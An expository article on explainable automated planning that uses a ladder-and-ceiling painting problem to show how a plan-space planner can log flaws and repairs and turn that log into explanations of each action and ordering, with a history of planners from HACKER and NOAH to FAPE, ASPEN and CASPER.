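# Explainable automated planning: how a planner can account for each action in its plan

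## Plans, planners and the questions people ask about them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A person describes a situation, a goal and the available actions, and a program called a planner works out which actions to take and in what order. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot, Shakey, to act on its own. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey's planner, STRIPS, in 1971, and much of the field's notation still comes from it. Applications since then include freight transport, a NASA deep-space mission, the card game bridge and video games.

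Explainable planning deals with the questions people ask about a plan once it exists. Someone who has to carry out, approve or change the plan may want to know why a step is there, or why it comes so early. Reading the plan often does not answer these questions, because an action may be there to make another action possible twenty steps later.

### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, when any other fact may be true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

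Classical planning makes four large simplifications: the planner is given the complete initial state, every action has exactly one outcome, only the actions in the plan change the world, and time is not modeled explicitly. Many planners relax one or more of these, but the basic concepts are easiest to understand with all four in place.

In Aiello and Georgievski's notation, an action *a* has a set pre(*a*) of preconditions, a set add(*a*) of facts it makes true and a set del(*a*) of facts it makes false. The action is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it turns *s* into the state *s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) ∖ del(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the first action is applicable in the initial state, each later action is applicable in the state produced by the previous one, and the last state contains every goal. Given enough time, anyone can therefore check a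 plan's validity by hand, without knowing anything about the program that found it.

Take a person who wants to paint a ceiling and also wants to paint the ladder that they stand on to reach it. At the start the ladder is dry, so ladder-dry is true. There is no paint to hand (has-paint is false), and the old tin that might have been in the shed is not there (tin-in-shed is false). The goals are ceiling-painted and ladder-painted, both false so far. Four actions are available:

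| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetPaint | none | has-paint | nothing |
| OpenOldTin | tin-in-shed | has-paint | nothing |
| PaintCeiling | has-paint, ladder-dry | ceiling-painted | nothing |
| PaintLadder | has-paint | ladder-painted | ladder-dry |

No action makes tin-in-shed true, and none makes a wet ladder dry again.

The plan is GetPaint, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder. GetPaint has no preconditions and leads to a state in which has-paint and ladder-dry are both true, as PaintCeiling requires. PaintLadder then wets the ladder, but no later action requires a dry one, and both goals hold. If the last two actions were swapped, the plan would fail because the ladder would already be wet when PaintCeiling began. Of the six possible orders of these three actions, only this one is valid.

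A valid plan can contain unnecessary actions. GetPaint, GetPaint, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder is also valid, because a second trip for paint does no harm. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost. A planner that guarantees only validity may well return the plan with the extra trip.

The painting problem is old and usually associated with NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), the system Sacerdoti (1975) presented in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the ladder-and-ceiling story as a general example of goals that interfere with each other. Cohen names no originator for the story and demonstrates NOAH on a different puzzle, with three blocks. Cohen's painter needs paint, a brush and a ladder; the version above drops the brush and adds the old tin. The problem is still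 used in teaching, for instance in the University of Texas at Austin's *Kinds of Planning*.

### Two ways to search for a plan

A forward-search planner starts from the initial state and tries actions one after another. In the painting problem, only GetPaint is applicable at first. After GetPaint, the planner can choose GetPaint again, PaintCeiling or PaintLadder. If it picks PaintLadder, the result is a wet ladder and a bare ceiling, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal, so the planner has to go back and try another action. If it picks PaintCeiling, it needs only one more action to reach the goal.

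Only five states are reachable here, so almost any search would work. Realistic problems are much larger. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which the action of loading a container onto a truck has 45 million versions. Forward search becomes practical only with heuristics, here meaning estimates of how far a state is from the goal. Modern planners derive them automatically from the problem description.

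When such a planner stops, it leaves a sequence of actions and perhaps a list of the states it visited. Neither explains that PaintCeiling comes second *because* PaintLadder would wet the ladder. The search only had to establish that one order led to the goal and the other did not.

A plan-space planner starts instead from a nearly empty plan and refines it. The idea that makes this possible goes back to Sacerdoti's *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975). People think of plans as sequences because they usually carry them out one step at a time, but a plan can leave the order of two steps open until there is a reason to settle it. This helps when there are several goals. A problem solver usually has no good reason to start with one goal rather than another (Sacerdoti, *Automatic Problem Solving*, 1981), and a wrong guess can lead to a long and useless search.

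*Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) gave a mathematical account of the kind of planning done by Sacerdoti's program NOAH. In Chapman's account, an unfinished plan represents all the complete plans that could be made by adding constraints to it. For example, a plan that contains GetPaint, PaintCeiling and PaintLadder in no particular order represents six sequences. If GetPaint has to come first, two are left. Planning ends when every remaining sequence solves the problem.

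Later work on plan-space planning uses a tidier vocabulary than NOAH's. Younes and Simmons (2011) set it out in *VHPOP*, which describes a planner they had entered in the 2002 International Planning Competition. A partial plan consists of actions, ordering constraints between them, and the causal links so far. If the actions contain variables, such as which ladder to paint, the partial plan also restricts what the variables can stand for. The plan begins with a dummy action, Start, whose effects are the facts of the initial state, and ends with another, Finish, whose preconditions are the goals.

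A causal link records that one action makes true a fact that another action, or the goal, needs. In the painting plan, one causal link runs from GetPaint to PaintCeiling and carries has-paint. Another runs from Start to PaintCeiling and carries ladder-dry. Each link also commits the planner to keeping the fact true from one end of the link to the other.

A flaw is a defect that the planner must remove before the plan is finished, and there are two main sorts:

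- An open condition is a precondition or goal that no causal link supports yet. At the very beginning ceiling-painted and ladder-painted are both open conditions. The planner repairs one by adding a causal link, either from an action already in the plan or from a new action. A new action brings its own preconditions with it, and these become open conditions in turn.
- A threat is an action that could fall between the two ends of a causal link and undo the fact that the link protects. PaintLadder threatens the link that carries ladder-dry from Start to PaintCeiling. In general the planner can order the threatening action before the link or after it. Here nothing can come before Start, so the only repair is to put PaintLadder after PaintCeiling.

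Using these definitions, the planner keeps a pool of partial plans and repeatedly takes one out to check for flaws. If it finds none, it returns the plan. Otherwise it selects one flaw, makes a new partial plan for each possible repair, and adds them all to the pool. If the pool is empty, the problem has no solution. The planner may have to go back and try a different repair, but never a different flaw, since every flaw must eventually be repaired. The order in which it takes the flaws can still greatly affect how much it has to search.

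OpenOldTin supplies has-paint, as GetPaint does, so a planner may add it and then find that nothing can support the new open condition, tin-in-shed. The planner then has to abandon that partial plan and return to another. If it records each flaw and repair along the way, the record will show why every action and ordering was added to the plan. A forward-search planner can't keep this kind of record because it doesn't build plans by repairing flaws.

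A plan-space planner's record of flaws and repairs is the natural place to look for the reasons behind its actions, but people have mostly chosen planners for their speed rather than their explanations. Younes and Simmons recount how plan-space planning dominated research in the early 1990s and then, within a few years, lost ground to heuristic search through states and to methods that treat planning as a constraint problem. Their own planner performed competitively in the planning competition, partly because it borrowed heuristics from those rivals. An explainer therefore cannot count on having a record of flaws and repairs.

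### What users ask

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat an explanation as the answer to a particular person's question. The question has the form "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", and the alternative the person has in mind is called the foil. People seldom specify the whole foil. For example, when someone asks why the plan does not use the old tin, the foil is any plan that contains OpenOldTin.

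Five questions come up repeatedly, and the painting problem can raise all of them:

- Why is this action in the plan? GetPaint is there because PaintCeiling and PaintLadder both need has-paint.
- Why do the actions come in this order? PaintCeiling needs a dry ladder, and PaintLadder wets it.
- Why not another action? OpenOldTin would also have provided paint, but it needs tin-in-shed, which is false at the start and which no action achieves.
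- Why did the planner drop a goal? Suppose that the ladder is wet from the beginning. Nobody can then paint the ceiling, and a planner that is free to leave goals out will return GetPaint, PaintLadder. The owner of the ceiling will want to know what happened.
- Why is there no plan? Suppose again that the ladder is wet, but that the planner must achieve both goals. It now returns nothing.

These questions differ in where their answers come from. One can justify GetPaint by pointing to the actions in the plan that use the paint. OpenOldTin does not appear in the finished plan, so the answer about the tin has to come from the description of the actions, a record of the search, or planning again with the user's alternative included. When there is no plan, the answer has to cover every plan that anyone might have proposed.

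Chakraborti and colleagues also say that a good enough answer should let the person verify that the foil does not solve the problem as required, or that it is no better than the plan on offer. The evidence needed depends on the property in dispute. If a user asks why the plan does not paint the ladder first, it is enough to show one precondition that would fail. If the user asks why there is no lower-cost plan, showing that every precondition holds does not answer the question, because it establishes only that the plan is valid.

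### Plan, algorithm and task model

People who ask even a simple question, such as "why does the ceiling come before the ladder?", may want different things explained. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes three things that may need explaining: the sequence of decisions and what led to it, the algorithm that made the decisions, and the environment as the system's world model represents it. In planning, that world model is the task model, the description of facts, actions and goals that somebody gave the planner.

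An explanation of the plan would be that painting the ladder makes it wet and that painting the ceiling requires a dry ladder. An explanation of the algorithm might be that the planner detected a threat to a causal link and added an ordering constraint, or, for a forward-search planner, that it tried PaintLadder first, reached a dead end and backtracked. An explanation of the task model would be that the model contains no action for letting a ladder dry.

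The last of these is easy to overlook. A user who would happily paint the ladder on Saturday and the ceiling on Sunday can follow every step of the reasoning about wet ladders and still think the plan's order is unnecessary. They would be right about real ladders, which dry, but in the task model a wet ladder stays wet forever. More detail about the plan or the search would not help, because the user disagrees with the model.

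Which object matters depends a lot on who is asking. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the end user from the domain designer, who builds the task model, and the algorithm designer, who develops the planner. A view of the search is mainly useful for debugging. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "model-based" if it uses the task model to explain the plan, whatever algorithm produced it, so the term covers a chain of causal links from an action to the goal. Baier and colleagues classify explanations by what needs explaining, and in their scheme the same chain justifies an action's contribution to the plan.

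A record of flaws and repairs does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Strictly speaking, it is information about the algorithm. But the threat from PaintLadder to ladder-dry follows from the definitions of the actions, so it would explain the order equally well if another planner had found the plan. Other entries, such as the planner trying OpenOldTin before GetPaint, reflect only how one particular search happened to run. Explaining the plan from the record requires separating these two kinds of entry.

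### Why a valid plan can still puzzle its reader

Although checking validity is only bookkeeping, a valid plan can still need explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons. One is that people have far less computing power than a planner. Checking a three-action plan with a pencil takes a minute, but Baier and colleagues note that plans can run to hundreds or even thousands of steps, and that just communicating a plan of that length is difficult. A reader may have every fact needed to see why step 40 is there and never connect it to step 900.

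The other reason is that the reader may be judging the plan against a different model of the task. Somebody who believes that the old tin is in the shed will find GetPaint wasteful, however carefully they reason. They need to be told that the shed is empty. Tracing the causal links would only confirm that GetPaint provides the paint, which they already accept.

Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that no explanation is needed when the reader's model and powers of inference both match the planner's. This seems slightly too strong. The plan with two trips for paint, for example, came from a planner that guarantees only validity. A reader with the right model and unlimited patience can verify that the plan works and see that the second GetPaint contributes nothing. They may still reasonably ask why it is there, and only an account of how the planner searches could answer them.

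## Recording each flaw and repair while the planner works

Explaining how a planner searched requires a record made during the search, because the finished plan contains neither the flaws the planner repaired nor the partial plans it abandoned. A plan-space planner already finds each flaw and lists the possible repairs, so recording them takes little extra programming.

### The planning loop with a log

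The pseudocode below always works on the newest partial plan and goes back to an older one when it gets stuck. Without the lines that begin with LOG or MARK, it is a simple version of the loop that Younes and Simmons use in VHPOP.

```
pool ← the nearly empty plan (Start and Finish only)
while pool is not empty:
    plan ← the newest partial plan in pool
    if plan has no flaws: return plan
    flaw ← the flaw chosen for plan
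    repairs ← the repairs for flaw not yet tried on plan
    if any repairs are left:
        repair ← choose one of them
        LOG flaw, repairs, repair, reason, parent
        put a copy of plan, with repair applied, into pool
    else:
        if flaw never had a repair:
            LOG flaw, "no repair", parent, "abandoned"
        MARK the entry that produced plan as abandoned
        remove plan from pool              (this is the backtracking)
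return "no plan exists"
```

Each entry has eight fields: the flaw, its type, the action that needs the fact, the repairs available, the repair chosen, the reason for choosing it, the parent entry, and whether the planner later abandoned the repair. The parent is the entry whose repair produced the current partial plan. Most of these fields are easy to fill in because the values are already in the program's variables, but the reason for the choice is harder to get right.

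Here is the complete log for the painting problem, with each flaw and its type in one column. This planner has no heuristic, so when it must add a new action, it picks one arbitrarily.

| Entry | Flaw and type | Needed by | Repairs available | Repair chosen | Reason | Parent | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ceiling-painted (open condition) | Finish | add PaintCeiling | add PaintCeiling | only repair | none | no |
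| 2 | ladder-painted (open condition) | Finish | add PaintLadder | add PaintLadder | only repair | 1 | no |
| 3 | ladder-dry (open condition) | PaintCeiling | link from Start | link from Start | only repair | 2 | no |
| 4 | PaintLadder could undo ladder-dry (threat) | PaintCeiling | order PaintLadder after PaintCeiling | order PaintLadder after PaintCeiling | only repair | 3 | no |
| 5 | has-paint (open condition) | PaintCeiling | add OpenOldTin; add GetPaint | add OpenOldTin | arbitrary | 4 | yes |
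| 6 | tin-in-shed (open condition) | OpenOldTin | none | none | no repair exists | 5 | yes |
| 7 | has-paint (open condition) | PaintCeiling | add GetPaint | add GetPaint | only repair left | 4 | no |
| 8 | has-paint (open condition) | PaintLadder | link from GetPaint; add another GetPaint; add OpenOldTin | link from GetPaint | adds no new action | 7 | no |

The planner's first real choice is at entry 5, where it can get paint in two ways and happens to try the old tin. Nothing makes tin-in-shed true, so entry 6 has no repair and the planner returns to the partial plan it had after entry 4. Entry 7 therefore has entry 4 as its parent, not entry 6.

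Following the parents back from entry 8 gives entries 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Together with entry 8, these account for the whole plan. Entries 1, 2 and 7 each add an action. A causal link also requires the action that supplies a fact to come before the action that uses it, so entry 7 puts GetPaint before PaintCeiling, and entry 4 puts PaintLadder last. Entries 5 and 6 contribute nothing to the plan, but they contain the answer to a user's question about the old tin.

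The parent field shows only what the planner had done just before, not why an entry was needed. Entry 2 has entry 1 as its parent, but the ladder would need painting even if nobody painted the ceiling. Finding what an entry depends on requires looking up the action that needs the fact. Entry 3 exists because PaintCeiling needs a dry ladder, and entry 1 added PaintCeiling. Entry 4 depends on entry 2, which added PaintLadder, and on entry 3, which created the link. A program can work all of this out from the fields already in the log.

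In a more realistic planner, the "abandoned" field should have at least three values, such as kept, failed and unfinished. VHPOP, for example, does not always work on the newest partial plan. It uses A*, a search method that picks the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, so it may leave a branch partly explored and never return to it. A branch can therefore be missing from the final plan either because the planner found that it could not work or because the planner completed a different plan first. If the log does not distinguish these cases, the planner may report that an alternative was impossible when it had never finished checking that alternative.

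### From HACKER to O-Plan

Several planners of the 1970s kept records like this for internal use, to find mistakes in a plan or to change it when something went wrong. *Rationale in Planning*, a 1998 review by Polyak and Tate, divides the reasons behind a plan into causal, dependency and decision rationale. Causal rationale is what an action is for, such as GetPaint supplying the paint for PaintCeiling. Dependency rationale identifies which parts of a plan would have to be removed if someone reversed an earlier decision. Decision rationale covers the alternatives and the grounds for picking one of them. The painting log contains some of each. Its "needed by" column is causal, the dependencies can be derived from that column as described above, and the columns on repairs and reasons concern decisions.

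Causal rationale goes back at least to HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged short programs for stacking toy blocks. In *Progress Report*, Sussman (1973) shows HACKER attaching comments to the code it writes, giving the purpose of each piece. For example, one comment marks code that prepares for moving a block. HACKER reads the comments itself when something goes wrong.

Suppose HACKER has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. Its first program puts A on B and then protects that result, so no later step may undo it. Next it has to put B on C, but it can't lift B until nothing is on top, and taking A off would break the protection. HACKER finds that every way of clearing B involves moving A, so it swaps the two steps. This is much like the reasoning in entry 4 of the painting log. At the time of the progress report, Sussman had not yet coded this debugging stage. Later that year,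 *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) presented HACKER as a program that improved with practice by storing and reusing the procedures it wrote.

HACKER also keeps a plain history of which piece of code moved which block. If the history shows that the program moved the same block twice with nothing in between, HACKER edits the first move to put the block in the right place immediately. In *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, an MIT thesis proposal, Miller (1975) went further and suggested keeping every successive version of a program. Miller wanted them mainly for debugging, but also listed explanation as a use.

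NOAH, the 1975 system, kept a table of the facts that more than one part of the plan made true or false. After NOAH added more detail to the plan, routines called critics used the table to look for conflicts with the rest of the plan. For the painting problem, the table would list ladder-dry, which PaintCeiling needs and PaintLadder makes false. Such a table is good for finding conflicts but less useful for showing which action supplies a fact to another.

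For each condition in a plan, goal structure records the point where a fact has to be true and an earlier point that makes it true. Polyak and Tate give the example of scaffolding that must be up at one step and was erected by a previous step. Such a record is very close to a causal link. Goal structure comes from Tate's 1975 thesis, *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver*, which is about what happens when the plans for several simultaneous goals interfere. Tate's planner Nonlin used goal structure to detect interactions and suggest orderings. Its successor, O-Plan, extended the idea to resources, so that an action could be in the plan because it provided a resource for another part.

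Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) drew these systems as a family tree, in which NOAH descends from HACKER and Nonlin descends from NOAH. The tree links O-Plan to Nonlin through DEVISER, a planner that could reason about time.

Dependencies came into planning in another way. *A Representation for Robot Plans* (Hayes, 1975) describes a program that planned journeys on a large public transport system and then simulated them. The program kept each plan together with the structure of the process that produced it, so it could change the plan if something unexpected happened on the journey. Polyak and Tate call this structure a decision graph. Each decision in the graph points to the parts of the plan that followed from it.

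Polyak and Tate illustrate the graph with a robot that has to push one of two boxes next to the other. The planner decides to push Box1 rather than Box2, to reach Box1 by going through Door1, to open Door1, and then to push the box through Door2. The robot arrives at Door1 and finds it locked. The program looks up the decision that put opening Door1 into the plan, removes whatever depends on going that way, and plans a route through another room. The choice of Box1 and the plan for Door2 are unaffected. A planner with ordinary backtracking would return to the choice of route and have to redo every later decision, including the plan for Door2.

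The same distinction matters for the painting log. If the owner no longer wants the ceiling painted, entries 1, 3 and 4 lose their purpose. Entry 2 is still needed, even though its parent is entry 1. GetPaint also has to stay, because entry 8 records a second use for it. A program that followed only the parent fields would discard the entire plan.

Daniel later added a decision graph to Nonlin, with one kind of node for choosing how to expand a task and another for choosing an ordering that stops two actions from interfering. Work on recording dependencies in planning also inspired truth maintenance systems, which record the assumptions behind each belief so that they can withdraw the belief if an assumption fails.

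Decision rationale had received the least attention of the three, according to Polyak and Tate. They sketch a possible record of it in a notation from engineering design, which lists the options for each question and the criteria for or against each option. In their example, a simple planner has to decide which of several outstanding goals to work on next, and its only criterion is to always take the first in the list. The record is accurate but fairly useless as an explanation, like "arbitrary" in entry 5. Most planners at the time did not expose even this much about their decisions, though O-Plan's designers had made exposing them a feature.

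Polyak and Tate also mention a study in which pairs of people worked out a plan together over a microphone. No pair simply listed the actions. They stated goals, brought up relevant facts, objected to each other's suggestions and asked for clarification. This is reasonable evidence that people making a plan want the reasons for its actions as well, although people who only have to carry one out may want less explanation.

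### More kinds of flaw

Open conditions and threats are enough for a planner that deals only with facts and the order of actions. Planners that handle time need more, as do planners that use decomposition, which means replacing an abstract task with the more concrete tasks that carry it out. Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and colleagues (2020), in *FAPE*, describe a planner that does both. Where the painting problem has facts that are true or false, FAPE has assertions about the value of something over a stretch of time, for example that a truck is at dock 2 from time 400 to time 500. It looks for three types of flaw:

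- An unsupported assertion is one that has no causal link yet. It corresponds to an open condition.
- Two assertions conflict if they might require different values of the same thing at the same time. This is FAPE's version of a threat. If PaintCeiling needed the ladder dry from start to finish and PaintLadder made it wet at some point, the two would conflict unless the plan kept them apart in time. Where the plan has not settled which ladder each action uses, the planner could also require two different ladders.
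- An unrefined task is one that the planner has not yet replaced with an action. To transport a container to a dock, for example, FAPE can choose a method that loads it onto a truck, moves the truck and unloads it, or a method that does nothing, if the container is already there.

The log can record all of these with a longer list of types and repairs. For an unrefined task, the "repairs available" are the methods, and the "needed by" field holds either the larger task it belongs to or the original request.

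One of FAPE's repairs is harder to record because the planner postpones part of it. Suppose a truck must be at a certain dock and an unrefined transport task might bring it there. The planner can commit to using that task before deciding which action inside it will bring the truck to the dock, then complete the repair once it has refined the task. The commitment changes nothing in the plan, so its log entry does not yet give a usable reason for anything. The later entry that completes the repair needs a pointer back to the first, or the log will appear to contain two unrelated repairs for the same flaw.

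In FAPE, as in the painting planner, a repair can add actions and constraints but never removes any. Bit-Monnot and colleagues use this fact to prove that applying more repairs never leads the search back to an earlier partial plan. It also makes FAPE's log suitable for explanation, because whatever a surviving entry added to the plan is still there at the end. To reverse a repair, the planner has to leave the branch, and then the entry no longer survives.

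### When a later repair undoes an earlier one

ASPEN, a NASA system from the late 1990s for planning spacecraft operations, does not have this property. Rabideau, Knight and colleagues explain in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System* that it can start from a complete schedule that breaks some of the rules. It then fixes the conflicts one at a time until none is left or it runs out of time, a method known as iterative repair. There are ten types of conflict, including activities that together use too much power and activities that need an instrument in a state it is not in. To fix a conflict, ASPEN may move, add or delete an activity. It can also connect or disconnect a timing constraint, and reserve a resource or cancel a reservation.

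The painting problem shows what this does to a log. Imagine a schedule with GetPaint at 8:30, PaintLadder at 9:00 and PaintCeiling at 10:00, where each job takes less than an hour. An iterative repair program might proceed like this:

1. The ladder is wet at 10:00, so the program moves PaintCeiling to 8:00.
2. There is no paint at 8:00, so it moves PaintCeiling to 11:00.
3. The ladder is wet at 11:00, so it moves PaintLadder to 12:00.

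The schedule now works, but the log still contains the entry for moving PaintCeiling to 8:00 to avoid a wet ladder, and PaintCeiling is no longer at 8:00. The log is a correct history of what the program did, but explaining the schedule entry by entry would produce a confusing story about a job that moved twice instead of justifying the final schedule.

A justification links each of a planner's expectations to the beliefs that support it, regardless of the order in which the planner arrived at them. Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues built one into a chess planner in 1990. The planner expects to save a threatened knight, for example, because it believes that moving the knight will block the threat, that it will make the move, and that it will do so before the opponent takes the knight. If it loses the knight anyway, it goes back through these beliefs to find the faulty one. If the loss came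 from a fork, in which a pawn attacks a rook and the knight together and only one can escape, the planner works out that it should have detected the threat sooner.

One can turn a history into something like a justification by testing which repairs still matter in the finished schedule. Moving PaintLadder back to 9:00 would bring back the wet ladder, so the third repair is still a reason for the schedule. Moving PaintCeiling back to 10:00 would now cause no conflict, so it does not have to be at 11:00, and neither of its moves justifies that time.

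ASPEN does not keep its past repair attempts, so it may retry a change that did not help. Rabideau and colleagues knew this and judged that preventing it was not worth the overhead. That judgment makes sense for a history that the planner has to consult at every step, but a log that the planner only writes to would add less overhead. They mention an earlier scheduler, the Operations Mission Planner, that kept a history of its own actions to avoid repeating the same cycle of actions. ASPEN also makes some decisions at random when no heuristic applies. For those decisions, the planner should record "random" in the reason field rather than an invented reason.

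Individual repairs can still make very good explanations. In *Using Iterative Repair to Increase the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, Chien, Knight and colleagues describe CASPER, which keeps repairing a plan while the spacecraft carries it out. They tested it on a simulated comet lander with two ovens for heating samples. The plan used oven 1 for all three samples, and then the researchers made oven 1 fail. CASPER looked for an activity that would fix the oven, found none, and switched the second and third samples to oven 2. It could have deleted those samples instead, but it always considers moving or adding activities before deleting the activity in conflict.

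In another test, the data from the second sample took up more memory than expected, leaving too little for the third. CASPER could either drop the third sample or send some data to the orbiter first, and it added a transmission. A log entry recording the memory shortage and this repair would be nearly enough to explain the extra transmission to an operator. The log has to include the amount of data that triggered the repair, because the original problem description does not contain it.

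### Rationales written by a language model

Some recent systems produce what looks like a log of flaws and repairs without any of this bookkeeping. *Matrix as Plan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to solve logic problems, such as deciding whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The plan is a list of reasoning steps instead of physical actions, along with a table of zeros and ones in which a one means that the row's step must come before the column's step. The model carries out the steps and then receives its own plan, working and provisional answer, with instructions to find the deficiencies, write a better plan and carry that out. The new plan comes with a "revision rationale" that lists the problems and how the model resolved them.

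As in the painting log, the fields are a defect, such as a missing prerequisite, and a fix, such as a new dependency between two steps. In the plan-space planner, the same variables supply the repair and the log entry, so the log cannot contain a threat that the planner did not detect. But in Chen and colleagues' system, a language model generates both the new plan and the description of what was wrong with the old one. The description could therefore include a fix that the model did not make, or omit a change that it did.

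In the experiments, removing the replanning stage lowered average accuracy by roughly five to six percentage points, which is some evidence that the model finds real defects. But accuracy measures only whether the answers were right, and a model could improve its answer while giving a poor account of what it had changed.

The table of dependencies allows a partial check. If the rationale mentions a missing prerequisite, the corresponding entry should have changed from zero to one, and an ordinary program can compare the old and new tables to see whether it did. This gets harder if the model has also merged or renumbered the steps. The comparison reliably lists the edits, but not the reasons for them. Neither table can show whether the old plan really lacked a prerequisite, because that depends on the logic problem.

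### Log size and reasons for choices

A full log grows with the search, not the plan, so the most effective way to keep it short is to search less. If a planner has to repair 20 flaws and each has three possible repairs, the surviving branch has 20 entries. In the worst case, the planner tries everything and the log has more than five billion. No planner would get that far, but planners can run out of memory even without a log. On one air travel problem, Younes and Simmons found that VHPOP ran out of its 512 megabytes under all four strategies they tried for choosing flaws. With a better heuristic, which accounted for reusing actions already in the plan, all four solved the problem in 18 to 27 seconds.

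There are also simpler ways to save space. An entry needs to store only the repair, not the whole partial plan, because a program can rebuild any partial plan by reapplying the repairs from the beginning. The planner can write the log to disk because it never has to read it back. It can also reduce a dead branch to one line, such as "OpenOldTin failed because nothing supports tin-in-shed". Discarding dead branches entirely saves more space but loses the answer to the question about the tin.

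Good heuristics make a planner's choices harder to explain because they replace reasons with numbers. VHPOP scores a partial plan by counting its actions, including Start and Finish, and adding an estimate of how many more it will need. This estimate is the sum of the values of the open conditions. A fact that is true at the start has a value of 0. Any other fact takes the lowest value among the actions that achieve it, where an action's value is 1 plus the value of its preconditions. A fact that nothing can achieve has an infinite value. In the version that solved the air travel problem, an open condition also has a value of 0 if an action already in the plan could supply it.

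At entry 5 of the painting log, VHPOP would give the plan with GetPaint a score of 5 and the plan with OpenOldTin a score of infinity. It would choose GetPaint immediately, so the log would have no entry 6. This is better planning, but the reason recorded in the log would be "5 is less than infinity", which doesn't help a person who wants to paint a ceiling. The useful reason, that the tin is not in the shed and no action puts it there, would be part of the score calculation and missing from the log. The planner can recover it by recording which fact made the score infinite.

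Entry 8 is easier to translate. Reusing the existing GetPaint step gives a score of 5, and adding another gives 6, because it adds one trip for paint. In larger plans, a score may be the sum of dozens of estimates, and the difference between a plan that scores 87 and one that scores 91 may not correspond to anything a person could name.

The estimates can also be wrong. After entry 4, the painting plan has four actions, counting Start and Finish, and two open conditions for has-paint. VHPOP estimates that each condition will need one new action, for a total of 6. The finished plan has only 5 because one trip supplies the paint for both jobs. Since an estimate can be too high, the option with the lower estimate won't necessarily lead to a shorter plan. A log may correctly record that the planner estimated a shorter plan for one option, but an explanation that leaves out the word "estimated"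 may be false.

Polyak and Tate argue that an explanation of why a plan contains one element rather than another must reflect the mechanism that made the choice. This is clearly right for somebody debugging the planner, so the log should include the raw scores. For a user who has to carry out the plan, a fact about the task is usually more useful, if there is one. There may be no such fact when two repairs had the same score and the planner picked one arbitrarily. The user should then know that either repair would have done, judging by the planner's scores.

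## Selecting and ordering the steps of the explanation

The painting log has eight entries for a plan of three actions. A reader who starts at the top would follow a failed attempt to open an old tin before learning where the paint comes from, and would then read about the paint twice. To turn the log into an explanation, a program has to leave out the failed attempts, connect the remaining entries to their reasons, merge entries about the same action, and order the result to suit the reader.

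### Setting dead branches aside

The account of the finished plan should leave out entries 5 and 6, the dead branch. A user may still ask about the old tin, so the program should move these entries to an index instead of deleting them. Planners that backtrack already do part of this by storing the remaining options at each choice point in case they have to return to it, as Polyak and Tate explain. An explainer also needs the options that failed.

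The index could file both entries under OpenOldTin, with a note that the branch split off after entry 4 and failed for lack of tin-in-shed. The program should keep the branching point because earlier choices can make a repair fail. Here, though, the old tin would fail in any plan. If the tin had been in the shed and another action in the plan had thrown it away, the answer would have to be narrower, because the old tin would be useless only when that action came first.

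Pruning removes what the planner abandoned, but it can leave actions the plan doesn't need. If the planner had added another GetPaint at entry 8, pruning would have kept both trips for paint, because each would supply one of the jobs.

### Connecting each repair to its reason

The parent fields give only the order of the search, so the program needs a second set of pointers. Each surviving repair points to the flaw it removed, and each flaw points to the repair that created it, or to the problem itself if the flaw was there from the beginning. For the painting plan, the graph is small enough to write as a table:

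| Repair | Flaw it removed | What created the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1: add PaintCeiling | ceiling-painted is open | the goal |
| 2: add PaintLadder | ladder-painted is open | the goal |
| 3: link ladder-dry from Start | PaintCeiling needs ladder-dry | repair 1 |
| 4: put PaintLadder after PaintCeiling | PaintLadder could undo ladder-dry | repairs 2 and 3 |
| 7: add GetPaint | PaintCeiling needs has-paint | repair 1 |
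| 8: link has-paint from GetPaint | PaintLadder needs has-paint | repair 2 |

A threat always involves a link and an action that could break it, so repair 4 has two pointers. If the planner added the action and the link in one repair, both pointers lead to the same entry. Every path through the graph ends at a goal.

Repair 8 also uses the GetPaint action that repair 7 added, but the graph has no pointer for this, because the ladder would need paint whether or not the planner had already dealt with the ceiling.

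### Merging entries

Repairs 7 and 8 both concern GetPaint, so they become one explanation step: GetPaint supplies has-paint for both jobs. Repairs 3 and 4 also belong together, because the starting state of the ladder is of interest only when something threatens to change it. The six surviving entries become four steps:

- PaintCeiling achieves ceiling-painted.
- PaintLadder achieves ladder-painted.
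- GetPaint supplies has-paint for PaintCeiling and PaintLadder.
- PaintCeiling comes before PaintLadder because it needs ladder-dry, which PaintLadder makes false.

Explaining the order of actions in separate steps prevents the steps from depending on each other in a circle. Putting everything about an action, including its position, into a single step works for the painting plan, but it can cause this problem in other plans. Suppose painting the ceiling also left the brush dirty, and painting the ladder needed a clean brush. The plan would then need a CleanBrush action between the two jobs. In the step for PaintCeiling, the program would have to explain that this action comes before CleanBrush because otherwise the brush would be dirty for the ladder. In the step for PaintLadder, it would have to explain that this action comes after PaintCeiling because painting the ladder makes it wet.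 Whichever step came first would refer to a job the reader had not met. With separate steps for ordering, the program can introduce both actions before it explains their order.

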